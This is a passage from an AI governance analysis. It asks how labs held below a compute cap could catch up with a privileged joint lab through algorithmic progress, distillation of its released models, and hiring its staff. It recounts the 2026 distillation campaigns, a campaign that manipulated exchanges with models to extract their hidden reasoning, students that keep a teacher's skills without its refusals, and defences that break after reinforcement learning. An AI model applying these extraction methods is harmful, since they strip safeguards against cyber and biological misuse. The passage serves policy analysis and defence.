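A capped lab that tries to reach the joint lab's level is catching up, so Scher's question fits the starting case. Whether his answer carries over depends on how much help the capped labs get. They would always know that the joint lab had succeeded. If safety measures made the joint lab's training inefficient, its level would be easier to match, as with the developer that overspends. But the capped labs could use the joint lab's outputs only if it released a model, as today's labs constantly do. If the joint lab kept its models and methods to itself, a rate between 3 and 10 seems more plausible than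 16 or 60, and catching up would take two to four years. If it sold access as freely as companies do now, a year and a half would be a fair guess.

The direction of all these figures is far more certain than their size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, illustrates this with three estimates of three- to fourfold a year. Two concern the cost of training and one the cost of running a model, and the post argues that their agreement is accidental.

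### Gains that appear only at scale

Every rate in the table assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs by the same factor. The excerpted formula in *A Rosetta Stone* makes this assumption because Ho, Denain and colleagues had too little data to test it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for improvements that grow with scale, found that they added very little, and left them out.

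*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes this with new experiments. Gundlach and his colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on increasing amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, and the MIT team extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a typical notable model of 2023. By their estimate, moving from LSTMs to the first Transformers improved compute efficiency 352-fold at that size. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training text, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. The other changes the team could account for, such as better ways to normalise signals inside the network, together gave a 2.6-fold gain and helped about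 equally at every scale.

Two discoveries account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of their value came from the growth of training runs, so a lab whose runs cannot grow would miss most of it. A lab that had already adopted Transformers in 2017 and kept its training compute fixed at the 2023 level would have gained the 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold improvements by 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a capped lab would need twelve years to close a hundredfold gap. This calculation leaves out better data and post-training, which seem to have been the main sources of progress since 2023.

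Scale-dependent methods would also widen the joint lab's lead when both tiers use them. In the MIT estimates, the combined advantage over the LSTM rises from about eightfold at 10^15 FLOP to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, slightly more than doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new architecture follows the same pattern and is three times as efficient as today's at 10^25 FLOP. At 10^27 it would be about twelve times as efficient, and the joint lab's lead in effective compute would grow from 100-fold to 400-fold even if the lab kept nothing secret.

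The experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of the 2023 models, and a trend that holds among tiny models may not continue to 10^22 FLOP, let alone 10^25. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. He points out in the Epoch AI review that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods cannot explain but better data can. A capped lab would be in the same position every year, with little growth in training compute.

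### Whether a capped lab can find the gains itself

A lab also has to discover improvements, which takes compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports from its review of past advances that researchers could not simply scale up the largest ones from smaller versions, and needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas fail at small scale but work at large scale. Ho suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of effort, because no amount of practice would have fixed its weaknesses. The MIT team concludes that if gains depend on scale, regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

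That would be good news for the joint lab, but a cap of 10^25 FLOP still allows large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5 × 10^24. Both models would have been legal under the cap and were close to the frontier when they came out. Labs have also found large gains at or below this scale. The paper compares two models that the Chinese developer Qwen released seven and a half months apart. The later one outperformed the earlier one with a tenth of the training compute, though it uses many more words per answer and so takes more compute to run.

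The cap may also obstruct discovery less than one might infer from the Chicago review, because a capped lab needs only improvements that work at 10^25 FLOP, and the law allows it to test those at full size. The lab is limited instead by how many tests it can run. If it has enough compute for ten full-size runs a year, it can test ten ideas properly and must judge the rest from smaller experiments. The joint lab's single run at 10^27 uses as much compute as a hundred of these tests, so the joint lab would learn much faster if it put that much compute into research. But a rule that limits only the size of each run doesn't limit how many runs a rich capped lab can make.

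Ho thinks the compute bottleneck may be weaker where progress comes from data, such as better practice environments for reinforcement learning. People can write these environments without a supercomputer, although they still need compute to check that they work. So a compute cap probably slows research in the capped labs, more for architecture than for data. Nobody has measured by how much. Slower research delays catching up only to the extent that the capped labs must rely on their own work rather than on published papers or what former employees of the joint lab tell them.

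### AI systems that do the research

If AI systems take over research from people, a lab's progress can lead to further progress, because better algorithms give the lab more and better researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case in which this loop accelerates without any new hardware. If that can happen, it would be one of the worst outcomes for an arrangement that relies on a hardware limit, because the limit would no longer affect how quickly AI becomes more powerful, and safeguards that suited the previous level of technology may fail within a short time.

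Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r. Each time a lab doubles its cumulative research effort, its efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If AI systems do all the research and a lab can run them in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling of cumulative effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the dividing line is r = 1. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and progress speeds up until something else stops it. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last, and the burst fades.

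Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In the Epoch AI review, Ho describes two errors in these estimates, one that would make r too low and one that would make it too high. The estimates assume that efficiency has tripled each year, but Ho guesses that it has grown tenfold, which would make r much higher. They also attribute all past gains to research effort, though some may have come from larger training runs that made old discoveries more valuable. AI researchers with no additional compute could not repeat those gains, so correcting for them lowers r. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will hold the loop back, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year, the size of the jump in MacAskill's example. A shortage of data could also slow the loop, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026)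 concludes that it is more likely to delay the loop than to stop it.

Suppose the joint lab gets such systems first and keeps them to itself. Its methods might then improve sixtyfold a year while the capped labs' methods improve sixfold, and its lead would grow from 100-fold to 1,000-fold in one year and 10,000-fold in two. If r is above 1, the lead could soon be so large that the size of the cap hardly matters. The joint lab would keep its relative lead, but only by letting AI systems improve themselves at full speed, which many of its supporters want it to avoid.

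If the joint lab holds back instead, the capped labs still get automated researchers on the same date. A capped lab whose algorithms improve sixfold a year matches the joint lab's day-one model after 2.6 years. If that model could do AI research, the capped lab's model can too, and the capped lab can start the loop without exceeding 10^25 FLOP in any run. The cap limits only the size of a single training run, so it doesn't restrict the inference compute needed to run thousands of AI researchers or the many small runs needed for their experiments.

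The test for automated AI research in MacAskill's treaty applies only to training above the threshold, so a lab that gains this ability through better algorithms in a smaller run would not be tested. Closing this gap would mean testing the capped labs' models whatever their size, and more often as methods improve.

### Restricting the research

A government that wants the gap to last can try to slow algorithmic progress at the capped labs. By the formula, a hundredfold lead lasts ten years only if efficiency rises by no more than 1.6-fold a year, and twenty years only if it rises by no more than 1.26-fold. The best guesses for today's rate are between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, so regulators would have to suppress most of that progress.

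The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who all work at MIRI, would restrict research. Unlike the arrangement here, it has no joint lab, because it would stop everyone from building more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but defend them on three grounds. Even ordinary progress, at threefold a year, would force inspectors to watch ever smaller chip clusters, until home computers became dangerous. A breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer could bring years of progress at once, with little warning. And some approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start.

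Article VIII of the draft covers improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the compute they need. It also covers work on better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites, which would help developers escape inspection. An international office would sort such research into work that states must monitor and work they must prohibit. States could not fund, host, teach or publish anything in the prohibited class. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

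Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they believe only hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies are critical, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They cite as precedents the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

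They acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unseen, though intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort. The law on banning publication is also uncertain. The United States dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, so its Supreme Court never decided whether a government may ban such publication.

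Research restrictions are even harder to enforce if most progress comes from improvements in data, because the same ordinary work can be both permitted and prohibited. A company that collects a million worked chemistry problems to build an application is also making a better general model. Interviews and employment records also work only while people do the research. Once a capped lab can run AI researchers, inspectors would have to know what its inference chips are computing, and Scher and colleagues say such controls would be more invasive than anything in their plan.

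The draft's proposed check on new methods is more promising. Inspectors at medium-sized training runs would check that the developer uses only approved methods, for example from an official list, and would treat anything novel as evidence of illegal research. In the starting case, runs near 10^25 FLOP are large, expensive and few, so this check could work even if secret research went on. A capped lab that found a better algorithm could not legally use it in the inspected runs. The list would have to cover training data as well as code, and the inspectors would see the commercial secrets of every lab they visited. The check would also miss small runs, which could be sufficient with an excellent new algorithm.

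Exempting a joint lab from a ban creates a problem that the MIRI draft avoids, because under that draft nobody makes the prohibited discoveries. In a two-tier regime, the joint lab keeps making them, so departing staff leave with knowledge that the capped labs are forbidden to produce themselves, and the prohibition makes that knowledge more valuable.

### Steering progress towards compute

The scenario *AI 2040* contains a gentler remedy. Its international body, the Consortium, tries to make most AI improvement come from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, which are hard to keep from spreading. Companies must also publish all their research, so none of them can profit for long from a private breakthrough, and they have less reason to look for one. Some gains would still be hard to pass on, such as huge collections of practice environments or methods that work only at very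 large scale.

In a two-tier regime, better algorithms help every lab, but only the joint lab may enlarge its runs, so only it benefits from progress that comes from more compute. If regulators could shift progress far enough from algorithms to compute, the capped labs would almost stop advancing.

Unfortunately, the cap encourages the capped labs to improve their algorithms. In *AI 2040*, several companies may scale up, so each can reasonably put its money into chips. But a capped lab that has reached 10^25 FLOP cannot improve its model with a bigger training run, so it has a strong reason to spend on algorithms and data, the only other ways to improve it. A tighter cap strengthens this incentive. The Consortium's openness rule weakens it only partly, because a company that publishes a discovery can still be first to bring it to market.

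The rule would also have drawbacks for the joint lab. If it has to publish, it cannot add to its lead with secret methods, and anyone who has a copy of an existing model's weights can try to upgrade that model with the published methods. In return, the joint lab could read about everything the capped labs learn, which it must do to recover its lead after a pause.

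## Copying from the joint lab's released models

A capped lab can close part of the gap without finding better methods. If the joint lab sells access to its model, as AI companies do now, a capped lab can send that model questions and train its own on the answers. How long this takes depends mainly on when the joint lab releases the model and much less on how much compute it used to train it. A joint lab with a hundred times the compute could then be only a few months ahead.

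### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals of Google published the method in 2015, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The teacher's owner can train the student on the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but an outside customer usually sees only the finished text and has to train the student on that.

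A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers or write training tasks for it. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accuses DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a rubric, to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Others want the teacher to write the tens of thousands of tasks that this kind of training needs. If better data is now the main source of progress, as Ho and Millidge suspect, a strong teacher model is a very good way to get it.

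Skills transfer well when they are visible in the text and the student can almost manage them already, such as breaking a programming job into steps or knowing when to use a search tool. The student learns an obscure fact only if a question covers it, and a small model has less room to store it. The teacher's behavior in situations the questions don't cover is also mostly lost.

A student model tends to approach its teacher's ability without passing it, because the training rewards agreement with the teacher. Even a perfect student would reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and a real one learns from only a limited sample of the teacher's answers. The developer can get past the teacher on particular tasks, for instance by training only on programs that pass a test, or by continuing with reinforcement learning after the copying. But those gains depend on the developer's own compute and ideas,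 so a capped lab can move beyond the joint lab's level only at its own rate of progress.

Anyone with the joint lab's weights has the model itself on the first day, while someone who distills from its answers first has to build a base model within the cap and then gets only an approximation. Good security against theft does little to stop distillation, which uses the same service that the lab offers its customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators of a July 2026 campaign got access to the models' reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

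If the joint lab published its weights, as some companies do, capped labs would need no time to copy at all.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three bought access from resellers.

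By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. The later figures in this table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the MiniMax figure comes from the February disclosure.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
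| MiniMax | over 13 million | before 23 February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | fourteen days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used its exchanges with Claude as training data for three successive versions of its Qwen models, and also used Claude to build training infrastructure and research model architectures. Access to a stronger model therefore helps a weaker lab in two ways. The lab can train its own models on the stronger model's outputs, and its researchers can use the stronger model to help design the next one.

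Copying also starts quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Other companies have reported similar activity. Google reported in September that some coordinated campaigns against its models exceeded 100 million prompts. OpenAI takes action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The July operation was much smaller, peaking at 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI linked the core of that operation to people associated with Moonshot.

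The accused companies have said little. In July Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In October The Information reported that new models from Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that this claim rests largely on anonymous sources, that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it, and that similar outputs do not prove copying.

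The American government has sided with its companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, condemned the distillation campaigns in an April memo. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its AI developers.

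Almost all of this evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, several competing firms report the same thing, and a company is well placed to count the traffic on its own service. The evidence for who sent the traffic is weaker, because outsiders cannot check the account data behind it. The evidence is weakest on how much the traffic improved the Chinese labs' models. Anthropic claims that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted, but as EconoTimes points out, the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes.

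### How much compute copying takes

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, so restricting chips restricts copying too. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would restrict it very little. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That makes 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a student that uses 10^11 parameters would need:

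6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 2 per cent of the cap, and the capped lab could use the rest for its base model. If the exchanges were ten times as long, as they might be in long coding sessions, the share would rise to 18 per cent. The token count and the student's size are guesses, and reinforcement learning afterwards would use more of the cap, but the cap leaves plenty of room for higher estimates and the extra training.

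### What students gain

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports a test of how much a student model benefits from a teacher model's full reasoning, most of which companies hide from customers behind a summary. Researchers trained two copies of one pretrained model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity, one using what an ordinary customer sees and the other using the exact reasoning.

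After the first round of training, the student model that had learned from the exact reasoning usually did better. After both students went through reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when the researchers let the models use the most inference compute they tested. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that with less compute, the student that had learned from the visible material did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can still limit how far cyberattack skills spread. The results also suggest that a customer who sees only ordinary outputs can get most of the benefit by training further.

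Outside researchers, however, have found that some defences that look effective just after distillation fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*). They think a defence is probably useless if it lets out enough information for someone to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

Comparing two students does not show how far either falls short of its teacher, which matters more here. In a carefully worded warning reported by ASIS International, Kratsios described cheap copies that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". A student can match its teacher on such limited tests and still fail much sooner on long tasks.

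The case of Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, suggests that copied skills can be dangerous. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling cybersecurity abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. CAISSI, an American government centre that tests AI models, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to get around. Zhipu's own research presumably contributed to these abilities too, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

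### The lag of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The time these models take to match the best closed ones roughly measures how fast capability spreads once a leader has it. Fogelson and colleagues put the delay at "often less than a year". In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the delay had been four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

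Distillation is only one reason for such short lags. The followers also do their own research, read published papers and hire people who have worked at other labs. Some tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. The lag between public releases can also understate the real one, because a leader may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

Even so, the followers' own research probably explains only part of why they trail so closely. Algorithmic efficiency rises 1.4-fold in four months if it triples every year, and 2.2-fold if it grows tenfold every year. A follower that relied on its own research alone could trail by just four months only if it trained with about half the leader's compute or more. Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, face American export controls on chips and may well have less compute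 than that. Help from the leaders, through copying or shared knowledge, seems likely to make up the difference.

### Release dates and the starting case

Let D be the time between the joint lab finishing a model and releasing it, and c the time a capped lab needs to copy a released model. The capped lab can take whichever route is faster:

catch-up time = the smaller of D + c and ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

R, the lead in compute, appears only in the second expression. Giving the joint lab ten times as much compute adds 2.1 years to the lag of a capped lab that works alone, but doesn't change the lag of one that copies an immediately released model, provided that a larger teacher takes no longer to copy.

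Four to seven months is a reasonable first guess for c, but it comes from labs with uncapped training runs. A student limited to 10^25 FLOP might get stuck some way below a teacher trained with a hundred times as much. The second column of results in the table allows for this by assuming that copying brings the capped lab to a third of the released model's effective compute, and that the lab's own efficiency then keeps tripling every year until it reaches the joint lab's day-one level.

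| What the joint lab does | Catch-up time if the copy equals the teacher | Catch-up time if the copy reaches a third of its level |
|---|---|---|
| Releases its model at once | 4–7 months | 16–19 months |
| Releases it after one year | 16–19 months | 28–31 months |
| Releases at once a model a tenth as strong | 29–32 months | 41–44 months |
| Never releases a model | 50 months | 50 months |

In the worst case, releasing the model immediately uses up nearly four of the 4.2 years that the hundredfold lead should provide. Each month of delay restores one month of the lead, up to the point where the capped lab would have caught up without copying. If capped labs improve tenfold a year, they would catch up in 24 months without copying, and a one-year delay would give the joint lab 16 to 19 of those months.

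In the third row, the joint lab compromises by keeping its best model for its own use and selling a much weaker one. The weaker model helps the capped labs up to a tenth of the full level and no further. In practice, the joint lab could do this by always selling its previous-generation model.

If the joint lab releases a model at once and then pauses, it has four to seven months before a good copy catches up, which is just about enough for MacAskill's short pauses. MAGIC's open-ended wait would require at least what the last row of the table describes.

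A release can also help national labs exceed an absolute ceiling. A joint lab may judge its model safe to sell because the model refuses to help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a student model can learn another model's skills without its refusals. OpenAI adds that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work for attacks, so blocking dangerous questions isn't a complete solution. The sensible test for a release is therefore what the model could do without its safeguards.

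MacAskill's draft treaty comes close to addressing this kind of copying. It defines a model as "secure" only if nobody can steal it or realistically alter it into an unsafe one. But the definition doesn't mention distillation, which builds a new model without altering the joint lab's.

### Access as a benefit and a leak

In the Forethought note, countries that respect the limit on training are "in good standing" and get equity, trade in AI-generated products, and cheap, restricted access to the project's models through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. MacAskill wants non-members to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the weights, spy on the project or race against it.

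The same access lets every capped lab in those countries train its own models on the answers of the joint lab's model. More generous access serves both purposes better. Suppose a hundred million people in these countries each had ten exchanges a day with the joint lab's model, a billion in all. Alibaba's campaign, at its peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, would have made up about 0.3 per cent of that traffic. Inspectors could narrow the search by monitoring accounts that send unusually repetitive requests, but a careful distiller could hide among ordinary users far more easily than on a service with few customers.

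Tight restrictions on the released models reduce copying, but they also make the models less useful. A country whose hospitals, schools and companies can use them only for a short list of purposes may decide that this access isn't worth accepting a ban on its own frontier training. If it leaves, it can build models above the cap, which is worse for the joint lab than a copy trained below the cap. The project would have to judge how much access each country needs to stay in.

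The trade clause opens another channel. AI-generated reports, software and lessons are samples of the teacher's output, and people outside the project can buy them without opening an account. Martindale similarly argues that companies today may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily but have little control over a competitor that buys conversations from third parties.

Equity is the only benefit on MacAskill's list that national labs can't learn from. He reserves 10 per cent of it for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If that share were larger, the project could withhold its best models and still pay for cooperation. This might not be enough, because a government that fears falling behind in medicine or defence wants the technology as well as the dividends, and it has to trust the project to keep paying.

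The countries that depend on access to the joint lab's models would not decide how much they get. Under MacAskill's rules, deploying a model or releasing its weights needs a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The founding members hold 67 per cent of the equity, so they can approve or block a release by themselves. Their control protects the lab's lead, but it gives the capped countries a grievance when the founders decide that a model is too capable to release.

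### Defences and what they cost

Companies have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. In OpenAI's tests of its own changes, automated attacks recovered the reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

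These are large improvements, but both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic expects copiers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. It says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new measures. Even a 99 per cent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 1.5 million, ten times the number that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. And if a student model can do nearly as well from visible answers plus further training, protecting the reasoning slows copying but doesn't stop it.

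Distillers also move to easier targets. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's best-defended public model, Claude Fable 5, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model. Sources told The Information that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. A joint lab would be better placed than any company is now, since nobody else would sell a model at its level. But distillers could still turn to its older models, or to a cloud provider that runs its model with weaker protection, so the lab would have to defend every copy it lets customers use.

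Customers can easily evade limits on use by spreading their traffic across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly three million exchanges a day through a little over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a daily limit of 100 exchanges per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts for the same traffic. One reseller network was already running more than 20,000 accounts in February, and by October Anthropic was describing networks with hundreds of thousands. Limits only work if the joint lab knows who its customers are. A treaty could help by making each government vouch for its own users and lose its good standing if they abuse the service, although a government would dispute any finding based on evidence it couldn't inspect.

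Google and others also alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the answers make poor training data. This harms honest users whom the system mistakes for distillers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to the post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. Some of these safeguards were invisible to users, and Anthropic soon apologised, calling this "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026). It had a reasonable motive for hiding them, because people can probe a safeguard they can see. But customers who cannot tell when an answer is deliberately worse cannot rely on any answer, which would be a serious problem for a joint lab that serves hospitals and governments.

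The October measures also have drawbacks. Some developers had to change their software, the filters wrongly block up to 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, and Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and significant revenue. With a billion exchanges a day, as in the example above, that error rate would mean up to a million wrongly blocked requests every day. A public body might accept lost revenue more readily than a company, but it would also have more governments complaining about the errors.

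Delaying release is the most dependable defence against copying, because nobody can query a model they cannot reach. Anthropic offered its most capable class of model to a small number of organisations before it opened Fable 5 to the public. A joint lab could do the same for longer, and let vetted hospitals or laboratories use the model on the joint lab's premises. But delay withholds medical and scientific help that may save lives, and the pressure to release grows as that help improves. It also does not stop staff from taking what they know elsewhere.

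Regulators could instead act on the student and count copied data towards the cap. The effect depends on the counting rule. If they count only the student's own training, the example above uses 2 per cent of the cap. They could also count the compute that the teacher spent on writing the answers. A teacher that uses 10^12 parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP for 3 × 10^11 tokens, which adds another 6 per cent. Neither rule would deter copying, because the total is at most 8 per cent of the cap.

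If regulators counted the 10^27 FLOP used to train the teacher toward the student's total, training on a single copied answer would put the student far over the limit, which would effectively ban training on the joint lab's outputs. As a compromise, regulators could multiply the compute spent on copied data by 100, in line with the joint lab's lead. The example would then count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the capped lab could use only about half of the data even if it trained on nothing else.

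Every version of the rule needs inspectors who can recognise copied data. They might manage this in the few large runs near the cap, where they would already be checking that developers use approved methods, and the joint lab could search its own logs for matching text. Copied data is harder to recognise if a capped lab has rewritten the answers in its own words, or bought them from people who used the joint lab's model legally. Ordinary web pages will also contain more and more text from the joint lab's models, so a strict rule would catch developers who never meant to copy.

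## Staff who move between the tiers

A joint lab that never sells access to its models can still lose its methods, because the people who developed them eventually leave. Their knowledge raises the algorithmic efficiency of whoever hires them. A capped lab cannot legally buy a larger training run, so it should be willing to pay these people a great deal.

### What a researcher can carry

Some training methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences that anyone who has worked with them will remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American policy institute RAND, examined how such knowledge leaks, with help from twenty experts in AI and security. It found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the Transformer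 was among the most valuable, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A leaked training method improves every model that its new owner trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have used it on each new generation of its own models. It would still have needed enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A capped lab that trains at 10^25 FLOP has all of these, so it could use leaked methods despite the cap, except those that help only in much larger runs.

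Staff also remember which experiments failed. Suppose the joint lab has tested a hundred ideas at full scale and found that five work. A capped lab that can do ten full-size runs a year would need ten years to test all hundred, but it could test the five a former employee names in six months. It would still have to test those five, since an idea that works at 10^27 FLOP may not work at 10^25.

Other knowledge is harder to pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge "can be formulated in words or symbols" (their definition, as given in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), so people can pass it on in documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Most people can ride a bicycle,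 for example, but could not write instructions that would teach someone else to. People acquire tacit knowledge by practising alongside those who already have it.

Early attempts to copy the atomic bomb were slow, even with detailed plans or staff from the original project. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb and had scientists who had worked on the original, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design.

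These delays had other causes as well. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have been slow whatever its scientists knew. Britain is the closer parallel to a joint lab whose staff go home, and its experience suggests that a few returning experts cannot bring back all of a project's skills. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, many of them engineers solving practical problems that the physicists had underestimated.

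Tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier between the two tiers of AI labs than it is with nuclear weapons. A training method usually exists as code that a copier can run, and a small experiment may give an answer within days, so learning by trial and error is much easier. The capped labs also already know how to train large models. They lack the skill to run 10^27 FLOP on a huge number of chips without the run collapsing, but the cap forbids them to use it anyway. Most of what they want from the joint lab is therefore knowledge that people can remember and explain. Hiring the joint lab's staff also brings whatever tacit skill does matter, which stealing documents doesn't.

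### Going home, changing jobs and staying put

An international lab would employ people from many countries. MacAskill lists access to other countries' talent as one reason for the United States to join the project he proposes. Some staff would be on loan from national laboratories or ministries and would expect to return. Their home governments would have paid for part of the project and would probably feel entitled to what their citizens had learned there. The AI Futures Project expects that if people regularly enter and leave the most advanced data centres, they will "almost certainly" report most of the algorithms to their governments.

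A country that quits the treaty could call all its people home at once. The Forethought note lists a threat to ban citizens from working on American AI projects as one way other countries could pressure Washington. This threat becomes stronger once the project is under way, because departing staff would take years of its research to a country that no longer accepts the cap.

Staff can also move for money, or because they dislike working for a government body. The joint lab benefits from mobility too, because people it hires from capped labs bring those labs' discoveries, which it needs to keep its methods current, especially after a pause. A rule that makes it very hard to leave would discourage people from joining.

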